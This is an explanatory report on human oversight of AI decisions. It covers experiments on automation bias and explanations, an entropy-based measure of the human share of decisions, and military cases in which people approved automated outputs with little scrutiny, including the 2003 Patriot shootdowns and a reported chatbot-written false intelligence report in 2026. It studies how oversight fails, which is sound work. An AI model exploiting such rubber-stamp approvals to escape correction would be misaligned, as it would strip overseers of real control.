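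Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model's explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians were trained to interpret such images, but seeing these explanations reduced the loss in accuracy by only 2.2 points.

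The size of the benefit from explanations is uncertain. Explanations recovered 2.3 points of accuracy, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. An effect at the top of that range would restore nearly two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased model, so the experiment does not prove that explanations are useless to clinicians. It does not support the persuasion account either, because clinicians who saw explanations did not do measurably worse with the biased model. The finding about automation bias is much firmer. Clinicians who would otherwise have been right in nearly three out of four cases made many more errors by following a biased model.

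*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes another experiment with specialists that had a similar result. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels that had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The experiment was one of only eight studies in the review, about 16%, with a low risk of bias.

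### Why people don't check, and how to make them

Checking an explanation takes effort, and people may decide quite sensibly that it isn't worth it. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues that support this view. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to understand, and people used them more often when good performance paid better. In simplified form, a check is worthwhile when

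chance of an error × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose a machine is wrong 10% of the time, a check reveals half of its errors, and each missed error causes an hour of extra work. A check is then worth up to three minutes. If the machine improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the same check is worth 18 seconds. People therefore have less reason to read a better machine's explanations, however good they are. The calculation changes if an error could kill someone.

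An explanation can help by making a check quicker or more informative, but being easy to interpret isn't enough. Casolin and colleagues gave 274 people AI advice with highlighted features, similar examples, both or neither. None of the explanations improved reliance compared with advice alone. Participants who saw examples relied more on wrong advice, even though the examples seemed to make the machine's predictions easier to interpret.

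Cognitive forcing means designing the interface so that people can't accept an output automatically. The simplest version withholds the machine's advice until the person has committed to a first judgment. People who see the advice first may look mainly for evidence that fits it. If they have already reached a different answer, they have to notice the conflict and choose between the two. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, but list explanations based on features or examples as having no effect.

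People who form their own judgment before seeing an AI's answer can still be misled by it. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with the AI's answer in view. In 203 cases the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 94 of these (46%) the participant changed to a wrong answer. In 481 cases the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right, and in 200 of these (42%) the participant changed to the right answer. Participants were therefore about as likely to abandon a right answer after bad advice as to correct a wrong one after good advice. Apparently they didn't know enough to tell when to keep their own answer.

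In a third step, participants saw an explanation or another aid. Showing the AI's confidence improved their accuracy. Asking them questions that prompted reflection on the AI's answer did not reliably improve it, and neither did asking them to enter their own confidence. Each group had only 18 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Forcing people to form their own judgement first also takes time. A radiologist can write down a first impression before opening the AI's report, but pilots deciding whether to reject a take-off, as in Inagaki's example, don't have time to do this.

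### The average result, and the role of feedback

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effect sizes are expressed as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither adding explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

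The relative skill of the people and the AI mattered much more. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One research team found both patterns with the same interface and the same AI accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
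| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people may be poorly suited to reviewing machines that outperform them.

Automation bias does not explain these losses, because someone who accepted every output would be exactly as accurate as the machine. If people with the final say are less accurate than the machine, they must have overruled it wrongly more often than rightly. On the fake reviews, participants made their own decisions, and many were bad. Giving people a larger part in a decision and improving the decision are different goals, and an explanation can help with one while hindering the other.

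That doesn't mean people should be removed from the decision. The meta-analysis covers the tasks that researchers chose, and its results varied greatly between experiments. The drone operator knew about the helicopter, and the software didn't. An experiment in which both partners see only the same photograph leaves out that kind of contribution. In tasks where people created something, such as text or images, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19), although not significantly different from zero.

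Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Without feedback, people can't learn when an AI tends to fail or what its explanations look like when it does. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions with feedback.

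Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data with this in mind. They again compared each human-AI combination with the better of the human or AI alone, so a positive g means that the combination did better than either alone.

| Studies that gave explanations | Effect sizes | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

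The second interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no benefit. The comparison is also correlational. None of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or clearer right answers. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. When they checked the other characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, the direction of the effect stayed the same.

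Bansal's participants received feedback and did better than either the person or the machine alone, whether or not they saw explanations. So when a study provides both feedback and explanations, the explanations may have contributed nothing to a positive result. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give some people only feedback, some only explanations, some both and some neither.

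Still, the idea is plausible, and it would explain some of the disappointing results. Berger and colleagues cite an argument by Hullman and colleagues that in many experiments even an ideally rational participant couldn't have worked out the right answer from what was on the screen. It is unfair to call participants biased for failing at that. If the idea is right, training staff on old cases with known outcomes, including some that the AI got wrong, would help a hospital get more from explanations. Staff would learn less from ordinary work, because the outcome may arrive months later or never, and Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning.

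### Explanations from language models

Older systems needed a separate method to produce an explanation, whereas a language model writes one by default, in fluent prose. This explanation supports the answer but may not describe how the model reached it.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect on 308 US adults. Each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictitious model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity in the summer of 2024, and made half of its answers wrong. Each response included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

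| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike, as the persuasion account predicts. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as a check should. (Agreement with the bare wrong answers was so high because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

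Whether the explanations were harmful depends on how often the model is right. If participants behaved the same way with a model that was right 95% of the time, about 65% of their answers would be correct when they saw only the model's answer, 71% when they also saw sources, 75% with an explanation and 77% with both. Persuasive explanations would then improve the results, but mainly by getting people to defer to a model that was more accurate than they were. An organisation that measured only accuracy could mistake the improvement for evidence of effective human oversight.

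Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For the question about Brazil, Theta answered yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million, roughly half of South America's total of about 430 million. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. Visible contradictions therefore help people reject wrong answers, but participants still usually agreed when the explanation contradicted itself. Because there were only three such explanations, and the researchers found the contradictions rather than planting them, the questions themselves may account for part of the difference.

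The sources had an effect even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The links were also genuine and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that broken or invented sources might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

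People who know the subject and want to win behave differently. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, each team agreed on a first answer, then saw two agents' answers, confidence and explanations before choosing a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, compared with 59% for an agent picked at random. Their final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 78% for always picking the better of the two agents.

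The players seldom abandoned a correct answer for an agent's wrong one (1.7% of the time) or failed to adopt an agent's correct answer when they were wrong (3.9%). The rate of this second error, under-reliance, rose to 64.5% when one of the agents happened to repeat the team's own mistake. A second agent that looks like an independent check can therefore entrench an error.

Explanations played a small part in the players' own account of their choices. When teams revised their answers, an observer attributed 55% of the decisions to agreement between the agents, 35% to the players' own knowledge and only 4% to an explanation. Players also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or wording close to the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right. The exception was explanations that cited specific clues from the question. Players responded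 to these, and they were a sign of a correct answer. They were also associated with a 12% increase in how often players gave up a wrong answer. The tournament was observational, so better explanations may simply have accompanied easier questions.

The teams improved with practice. On the hardest questions, they picked the right agent in 27% of disagreements early on and in 75% later. They could see which agents succeeded and failed, so the improvement fits Berger and colleagues' argument about learning.

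### Laypeople, professionals and current systems

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies relied on novices, and about a third used a simulated AI. Bansal, Casolin, Chen, Kim and their colleagues also mainly studied people without special expertise. Their experiments are good evidence about consumers who ask a chatbot a factual question, but weaker evidence about radiologists or pilots, who have more knowledge to check with and more to lose from a mistake. The trivia players had real expertise, but their decisions didn't affect patients. The studies of clinicians and neurosurgeons are the closest match to high-stakes work, but they used systems that classify images and highlight parts of them as explanations. A doctor can question a language model and ask for its evidence, which might make its answers easier to check or more persuasive.

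The language models in these experiments are also much less capable than those of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and probably fewer that a reader can catch by comparing two numbers in the same paragraph, so readers will less often have the cue that helped Kim's participants. The findings about people should hold for longer, because a better model doesn't give its users more time or knowledge.

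Rare errors are the hardest condition to reproduce in a laboratory. If a model is wrong in one case out of 200, a doctor who reviews 40 cases a day will meet an error about once a week. At that rate, a typical experiment of 30 cases would have an 86% chance of containing no errors, so researchers have to make the model err far more often than it really does. Participants therefore get much more frequent practice at catching errors than the doctor gets at work.

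## Measuring the human share of a decision

A doctor may sign every diagnosis but overrule the diagnostic model only once a week. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, define such a person's contribution as the share of the variation in outcomes that the machine's output cannot account for. They treat this share as a measure of causal responsibility, averaged over many decisions. It does not measure duties, blame or legal liability.

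### Entropy and the formula

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, because "heads" is usually a good guess, and a two-headed coin has none. If each possible outcome has a probability p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Suppose a machine classifies each case as yes or no, and a person who sees the classification makes the final choice. Call the classification Y and the choice X. H(X) is how uncertain an observer is about the person's choice before learning anything about the case. H(X|Y), the conditional entropy, is how uncertain the observer still is after seeing the machine's classification. The human share is

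Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

If the person always follows the machine, an observer who knows Y also knows X, and the share is zero. If the person's choices have nothing to do with the machine's output, knowing Y doesn't help the observer predict X, and the share is 100%.

An analyst can calculate the conditional entropy from a log of decisions, using

H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair, the classification and the choice taken together. (Two later papers on the model subtract H(X) at this step, which is a misprint.)

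For example, if a machine outputs yes half the time, H(Y) is one bit. If the operator agrees with 95% of its outputs, whether they are yes or no, the operator also says yes half the time, so H(X) is one bit. Both choose yes in 47.5% of cases and no in another 47.5%, while each of the two kinds of disagreement occurs in 2.5%. The entropy of the pair is therefore 1.286 bits. Subtracting the machine's one bit leaves 0.286 bits, a human share of about 29%.

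| Operator agrees with the machine | Entropy of the pair (bits) | After subtracting H(Y) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 2.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 70% | 1.881 | 0.881 | 88% |
| 95% | 1.286 | 0.286 | 29% |
| 99% | 1.081 | 0.081 | 8% |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0 | 0% |

This operator's share of the decision is much larger than the 5% of cases in which they overrule the machine, because rare disagreements are hard to predict.

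### Sensitivity, preferences and the last word

To predict the human share before a system is in use, Douer and Meyer used signal detection theory to model when a sensible person would disagree with the machine. The theory treats the person and the machine as two detectors with different evidence. Each detector's readings tend to be higher for a real target than for a harmless look-alike, and it reports a target when a reading exceeds its threshold. Detection sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average reading for targets and the average for look-alikes, in standard deviations. With a threshold halfway between the averages, a detector with a d′ of 0 does no better than chance, one with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time, and one with a d′ of 2.3 is right 87% of the time.

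A rational person who knows how good the machine is will need less evidence to say yes when the machine's output is yes, and more when it is no. The better the machine is compared with the person, the larger this adjustment becomes, until the person's own evidence hardly ever changes the answer. In Douer and Meyer's numerical example, one object in five is a target. The human share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is very close to zero when the machine is more than three times as sensitive. When the machine is less than a third as sensitive as the person, the human share is nearly 100%.

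When the person and the machine are equally sensitive, the person's share is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor. A high share can therefore mean that the machine is too weak to help much.

The threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a machine's designers fear missed targets far more than the operator does, the machine will flag many objects that the operator would let pass. In an example with a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the human share is below 10% when their thresholds match, but rises to 40–50% when the thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. Even an accurate machine gives poor advice to an operator with different priorities, who therefore has good reason to rely on it less.

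Douer and Meyer also found that approval and veto arrangements can give the same human share. The person has the same information and the final say in both, so a rational person makes the same choices. This holds only if the person always answers in time. Suppose the machine proposes an action in half of all cases, and the operator answers only half of the proposals, at random, and agrees with every one they answer. The operator's share is then zero under a veto rule but 62% under an approval rule, entirely because of the random failures to answer.

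Real operators may also behave differently under the two arrangements. In *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, Saad and Meyer (2025) tested an adapted version of the model on 400 people. Participants tended to contribute less when they only supervised the automation's decisions than when it advised them. The equal shares therefore apply to ideal operators, and a designer shouldn't rely on them when choosing between the two arrangements.

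### Sixty students and a factory task

The model assumes that people use the machine's output perfectly. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested how far real behaviour departs from this assumption. Sixty students played quality inspectors in a simulated factory where 40% of items were defective. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items were longer on average, but the two groups overlapped, so students could not reliably identify them by length alone. A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified the item. Students gained a point for each right answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

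Half of the students saw rectangles that overlapped heavily, which limited their own sensitivity to 1. The others saw clearer differences, which gave them a sensitivity of 2.3. Every student used both a weak system with a sensitivity of 1 and an accurate one with a sensitivity of 2.3. They judged 100 items with each system, and the first 50 were for learning.

| Student | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Best possible joint sensitivity | Achieved |
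|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Accurate | Weak | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The model did well in three of the four conditions. But weak students with the accurate system took nearly four times the share they should have, and their joint sensitivity was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. Douer and Meyer attribute this to the students overestimating their own ability compared with the system's. In the worked example, an operator with a 12% share would agree with the machine about 98% of the time, and one with a 46% share about 90% of the time, so a modest number of unjustified disagreements is enough to produce a gap this large.

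Douer and Meyer propose using the share to measure meaningful human involvement, since a person with no causal responsibility can hardly be in control. This seems right as a minimum requirement, but the extra 34 points in the weak students' share made the results worse. A regulator who required a share of at least 40% would have approved the way these students worked and rejected the more accurate alternative.

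The students also rated their own responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7. Weak students rated themselves 2.5 with the accurate system and 4.3 with the weak one, while accurate students rated themselves 3.9 and 4.9. These ratings put the four conditions in the same order as the measured shares, and Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution quite accurately. But the ratings depended more on how good the system seemed than on what the students had contributed. A seven-point scale also can't show whether someone with a 46% share felt 46% responsible.

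Participants also rated whether another person using the system would remain responsible. Their ratings averaged 5.9 with the weak system and between 4.3 and 5.0 with the accurate one. Douer and Meyer rescaled these answers to compare them with the self-ratings and found a similar pattern.

A second experiment, with 30 students, tested the prediction about preferences. All were weak inspectors, and both systems were accurate, but one used a threshold so low that it caught 99.6% of defects and also flagged 65% of intact items. The model predicted that the human share would rise from 12% with the matching threshold to 73% with the low one, and the measured share rose from 43% to 85%. This is good support for a surprising prediction. With the matching threshold, the measured share exceeded the predicted one by about as much as in the first experiment. Most participants in both experiments were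 engineering students, though, and unlike most doctors they learned at once whether each answer was right.

### What the formula counts as a contribution

The operator in the worked example who disagrees with 30% of outputs has a share of 88%, whether those disagreements catch the machine's errors or are random. An operator who reverses every output has a share of zero, because an observer could predict each choice perfectly from the machine's output, even though the reversals have a very large effect on what happens.

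If the machine makes no errors during a period, the human share also can't show whether anyone was prepared for one. Suppose a radiologist examines every X-ray carefully, reaches the right diagnosis alone and then finds that the machine's diagnosis is the same. A colleague approves the same diagnoses without looking at the X-rays. Both have a share of zero because neither changes the result, but the radiologist's work would matter if the machine made an error.

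*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) divides the information more finely, into what only the person contributes, what only the AI contributes, what they both have, and what emerges only when the two are combined. The drone team's western detour belongs to the last group, since finding it took both the software's radar analysis and the operator's news of the helicopter. In these terms, Douer and Meyer's formula assigns all the shared information to the machine and the emergent information to the person, along with the person's own information and any random noise.

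A measure tied to correct answers would not reward noise. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) calculates how much the information in a set of decisions would help someone choose correctly, so a coin toss would score zero. In one experiment, the AI's predictions provided about 65% of the possible value and people's unaided decisions about 15%. People who saw the AI's predictions reached only about 30%, so their final decisions lost more than half of the value in those predictions. To use this measure, the analyst has to know the right answers, which a log of approvals and refusals doesn't contain.

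*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates how much new information an AI adds to what a person already knows from how badly the person misuses it. This distinction fits the weak inspectors well, because the accurate system gave them a lot of new information and they discounted it. Douer and Meyer's share combines both effects in one number, although comparing the predicted share with the measured one helps to separate them.

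The formula also does not account for how much is at stake. Suppose the drone's software recommends a manoeuvre in half of all cases, and the operator blocks one recommendation in every thousand and otherwise follows the software. The operator's share is about 0.6%, whether each refusal prevented a collision with a helicopter or was a slip of the finger. An organisation that removed the operator because of the low share might be giving up the most valuable decisions in the operation.

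Such rare refusals are also hard to measure. An operator who disagrees with 1% of outputs has a 61% chance of never disagreeing in 50 decisions, in which case the log would give a human share of zero. Larger samples help only if the person and the machine stay the same, as the model assumes. In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer (2023) developed a version of the model for decisions that unfold over time. They found that human responsibility can be very sensitive to a drop in the operator's ability, such as from fatigue, which they called a "Responsibility Cliff". An average over a twelve-hour shift could hide the hour in which the operator stopped contributing.

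The original formula includes neither time pressure nor decision time. *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025) reports an experiment with decisions in several linked stages. Participants mostly made up their minds in the first stage, and they typically took longer to decide when they had the machine's advice. Their choices also followed how accurate they believed the system to be, and this belief was not always correct. A log of final answers would not show that later advice came after most people had decided.

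The formula gives no share to people who don't operate the machine, because it counts everything that follows from the machine's output as the machine's. In the second student experiment, the factory's choice of threshold roughly doubled the inspectors' share, although their ability had not changed. Whoever decided which routes the drone's software can propose has influenced every choice the operator makes from its list. When the operator's share is small, somebody or something else determined the outcome, and an investigator still has to find out who chose the threshold, the data and the list of options.

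These difficulties extend beyond one formula. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), on AI-assisted mathematics research, notes that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning unless someone specifies what it measures. A person's reformulation of a problem may enable the AI to prove an intermediate result, which the person then uses to finish the proof. The paper favours describing who did what. That is good advice for operators too, but Douer and Meyer do specify what they measure, and their number can reveal a sham approval that a description of duties would hide.

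### When an explanation changes the share

The formula suggests some effects of explanations, although Douer and Meyer did not vary explanations in their experiments. An explanation should raise the human share when it helps people use knowledge the machine lacks. For example, the drone software's list of constraints left out air traffic. An observer who saw only the software's output could not have predicted that an operator who knew about the helicopter would reject the eastern route.

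An explanation should lower the human share when it makes people agree more often. If the operator in the worked example goes from agreeing 95% of the time to 99%, the share drops from 29% to 8%. This happens whether the operator accepts more errors or rejects good advice less often. The weak student inspectors would have done better with a lower share.

The answers Kim and colleagues collected with their fictitious model, Theta, give a rough illustration. If Theta said yes half the time and participants treated its yes and no answers alike, their share would have been about 85% when they saw only the answer, 71% with an explanation and 87% with sources. Their accuracy was about 45%, 48% and 53%, respectively. Explanations reduced the participants' share but slightly improved their accuracy, while sources slightly increased both. The change in share alone would not be enough to tell which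 aid was more useful.

The calculation also depends on what the analyst counts as the machine's output. Douer and Meyer's general formula includes the data the machine gathered and its analysis, as well as its final classification. Suppose an operator rejects every proposal whose displayed confidence is below 60% and accepts the rest. If the analyst counts only the proposals, the rejections look like the operator's contribution. Once the displayed confidence is included, they are fully predictable and the human share is zero. A transparent display can therefore make operators look more independent than they are when the analyst leaves out the information it shows.

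### Judging one decision afterwards

An average over many decisions can't show how much a person contributed to a particular accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two measures for a single event. The first takes the probabilities a rational person would assign using all the evidence and compares them with those based only on the machine's information and those based only on the person's own observations. The closer the probabilities based on all the evidence are to those based on the person's observations, the larger the human share. The second measures how reasonable the person's action was, given everything they knew at the time.

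In one example, a fifth of all cases are real signals. The machine reports a signal, but the person has seen strong evidence against one. The probability of a signal is 72% based on the machine's report alone, 1% based on the person's observation alone, and 8% based on both. The person rejects the case, and it turns out to be a real signal. The human share in forming the judgment is 79%, but the decision is reasonable because rejecting has an expected payoff of 7.6 and accepting has one of −8.4. A person can thus have most of the causal responsibility for a bad outcome without having made a mistake.

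The measure of reasonableness depends on the units of the payoffs. A choice that is a quarter of a point worse than the best one scores 78%, but it scores almost zero if the investigator counts the same payoffs in hundredths of a point. Investigators would have to agree on a scale beforehand, or they could make almost any imperfect choice look reasonable or unreasonable.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the original formula outside the laboratory, to an Israeli dairy with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor signals that a tank is empty, the control-room operator starts an automatic wash. About once a month, a sensor falsely signals that a tank is empty, and washing the tank ruins the milk. But 99.975% of the alerts are true, and even when the operator believes an alert is false, the tank is empty about 99.8% of the time.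 Washing a tank that contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, while inspecting an empty one costs 750 in lost production. The cheapest policy is therefore always to obey the alert, which gives the operator a share of zero.

Five employees then judged an imagined case in which the operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the person in the story bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker held that person fully or almost fully responsible. In another case, the operator doubted an alert, went to check and found the tank empty. Three of the five still held the operator responsible for the 15-minute delay. Douer and colleagues describe these ratings as anecdotal, but a later laboratory experiment with pairs of participants had a similar result. In *Judging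 One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) found that observers gave too little weight to the system's capabilities when they judged the person using it.

The dairy managers were not simply biased, however. In the first story, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a tank normally lasts about four hours. At the dairy's costs, a check is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13%, and here the chance was surely far higher. The supervisor, who was away from the control room, argued that the operator could have called. That is fair for this one alert, but the tanks produce about 144 alerts a day, and nobody would call about them all. If the control-room screen had shown when each tank was last filled, the operator could have noticed the problem without calling.

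## Approval under time pressure in military targeting

Officers who approve air strikes have the same difficulty as the dairy's operator when software proposes targets faster than they can check them. Armed forces cite these approvals as proof that a person made the decision, but how much an approval proves depends on the time and evidence the officer had.

### From sensor to strike

American forces divide an attack on a newly found target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. AI can contribute to all of them. The table shows a simplified version for a stationary target, such as a building that might store missiles.

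| Step | What AI can do | Who decides | What that person can check without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Filter video, satellite images and intercepted messages | An analyst, who chooses where to search | The raw material, given many hours |
| Identify | Label the building a probable missile store | An analyst, who confirms or rejects the label | Newer images, other intelligence |
| Nominate | Rank the building among other targets and draft the case for attacking it | A targeting officer, who adds it to a list | The sources behind the draft, if it cites them |
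| Plan | Propose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians | Planners, with advice from lawyers | Maps, lists of schools and hospitals |
| Approve | Summarise the file | A commander | Often only the file and the staff's answers |
| Strike | Guide the weapon | The crew that launches it | Very little, if the weapon is a long-range missile |
| Assess | Compare images from before and after | An analyst | New images, accounts from the ground |

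The commander has the most authority but usually the least direct contact with the evidence. The commander never sees the buildings that the filter discarded, and the ones it wrongly kept come with a label, a rank and a well-written case.

Several people check the target along the way, but this is reassuring only if they use different evidence. Suppose three reviewers each catch 70% of wrong targets. If their checks are independent, all three miss a wrong target 2.7% of the time. If they all consult the same out-of-date database, the figure could be as high as 30%, because the same error can mislead all three.

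### Seconds per proposal

The time available for each approval follows from a division:

seconds per proposal = 3,600 × approvers ÷ proposals per hour

| Proposals per hour | One approver | Four approvers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 60 | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| 240 | 15 seconds | 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

Emelia Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour to select or dismiss targets. The corps was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from many sensors and helps staff find and select targets. If twenty people shared the work and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each decision.

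If a proper check takes five minutes, one approver can do 12 an hour, so at 60 proposals an hour the backlog grows by 48 every hour. The unit can add approvers, slow the software down, leave targets unapproved or check less carefully. Checking less carefully is the hardest of these to detect, because the log then shows 60 approvals an hour and no backlog.

People may also use less time than they have. In an investigation of the Israeli army's Lavender system for +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham (2024) quoted an intelligence officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The army denied using AI to identify militants and stated that its analysts had to examine each target independently. Fifty targets in an eight-hour day would leave almost ten minutes for each, so the number of targets alone doesn't explain the 20 seconds. Pressure from superiors could produce such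 haste, and so could the automation bias that clinicians showed in the X-ray experiment.

### The Patriot errors of 2003

The Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot unit in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry report, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working, and the unit lacked communications equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the airspace. The computer's criteria were broad enough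 to cover many types of anti-radiation missile used around the world. The crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats and had covered little about how to spot a false alarm.

The crew had full authority to hold fire. But nearly everything they knew about the aircraft came from the system whose classification they were supposed to judge, and they believed the aircraft was about to hit them.

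On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former soldier who has worked on Pentagon autonomy policy, describes how an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" in case an order to fire came. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although the people involved thought it still needed approval to fire.

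In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft during the campaign and nine engagements with enemy missiles. If the system had misclassified one flight in 5,000, it would have raised about eight false alarms alongside the nine real ones. In an attack by 900 missiles, the same error rate would have made fewer than 1% of its alarms false. The board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war.

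John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the accidents, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. This describes nominal control well, although training could not have supplied the missing data about the Tornado.

### A chatbot's report on a Chinese ship

Patriot crews knew that a computer had classified the target, but the readers of a more recent intelligence report apparently didn't know that AI had helped write it. Because of that report, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September.

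Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI to rewrite this conclusion in the military's usual report format, then circulated the report.

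Commanders relied on that report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air, according to the CNN excerpt in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

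CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources. Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) notes that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's requests for comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply either. Both articles relay CNN's story, so they don't confirm it independently. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

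If the account is right, the chatbot had no authority over the ship but nearly determined what happened to it. Presenting its conclusion in a familiar format made matters worse, because officers are used to assuming that an analyst has weighed the sources behind such reports. A label showing which parts came from AI would have given them a reason for doubt. A copy of the manifest would have been more useful, because an officer could have checked the claim about nuclear components against it.

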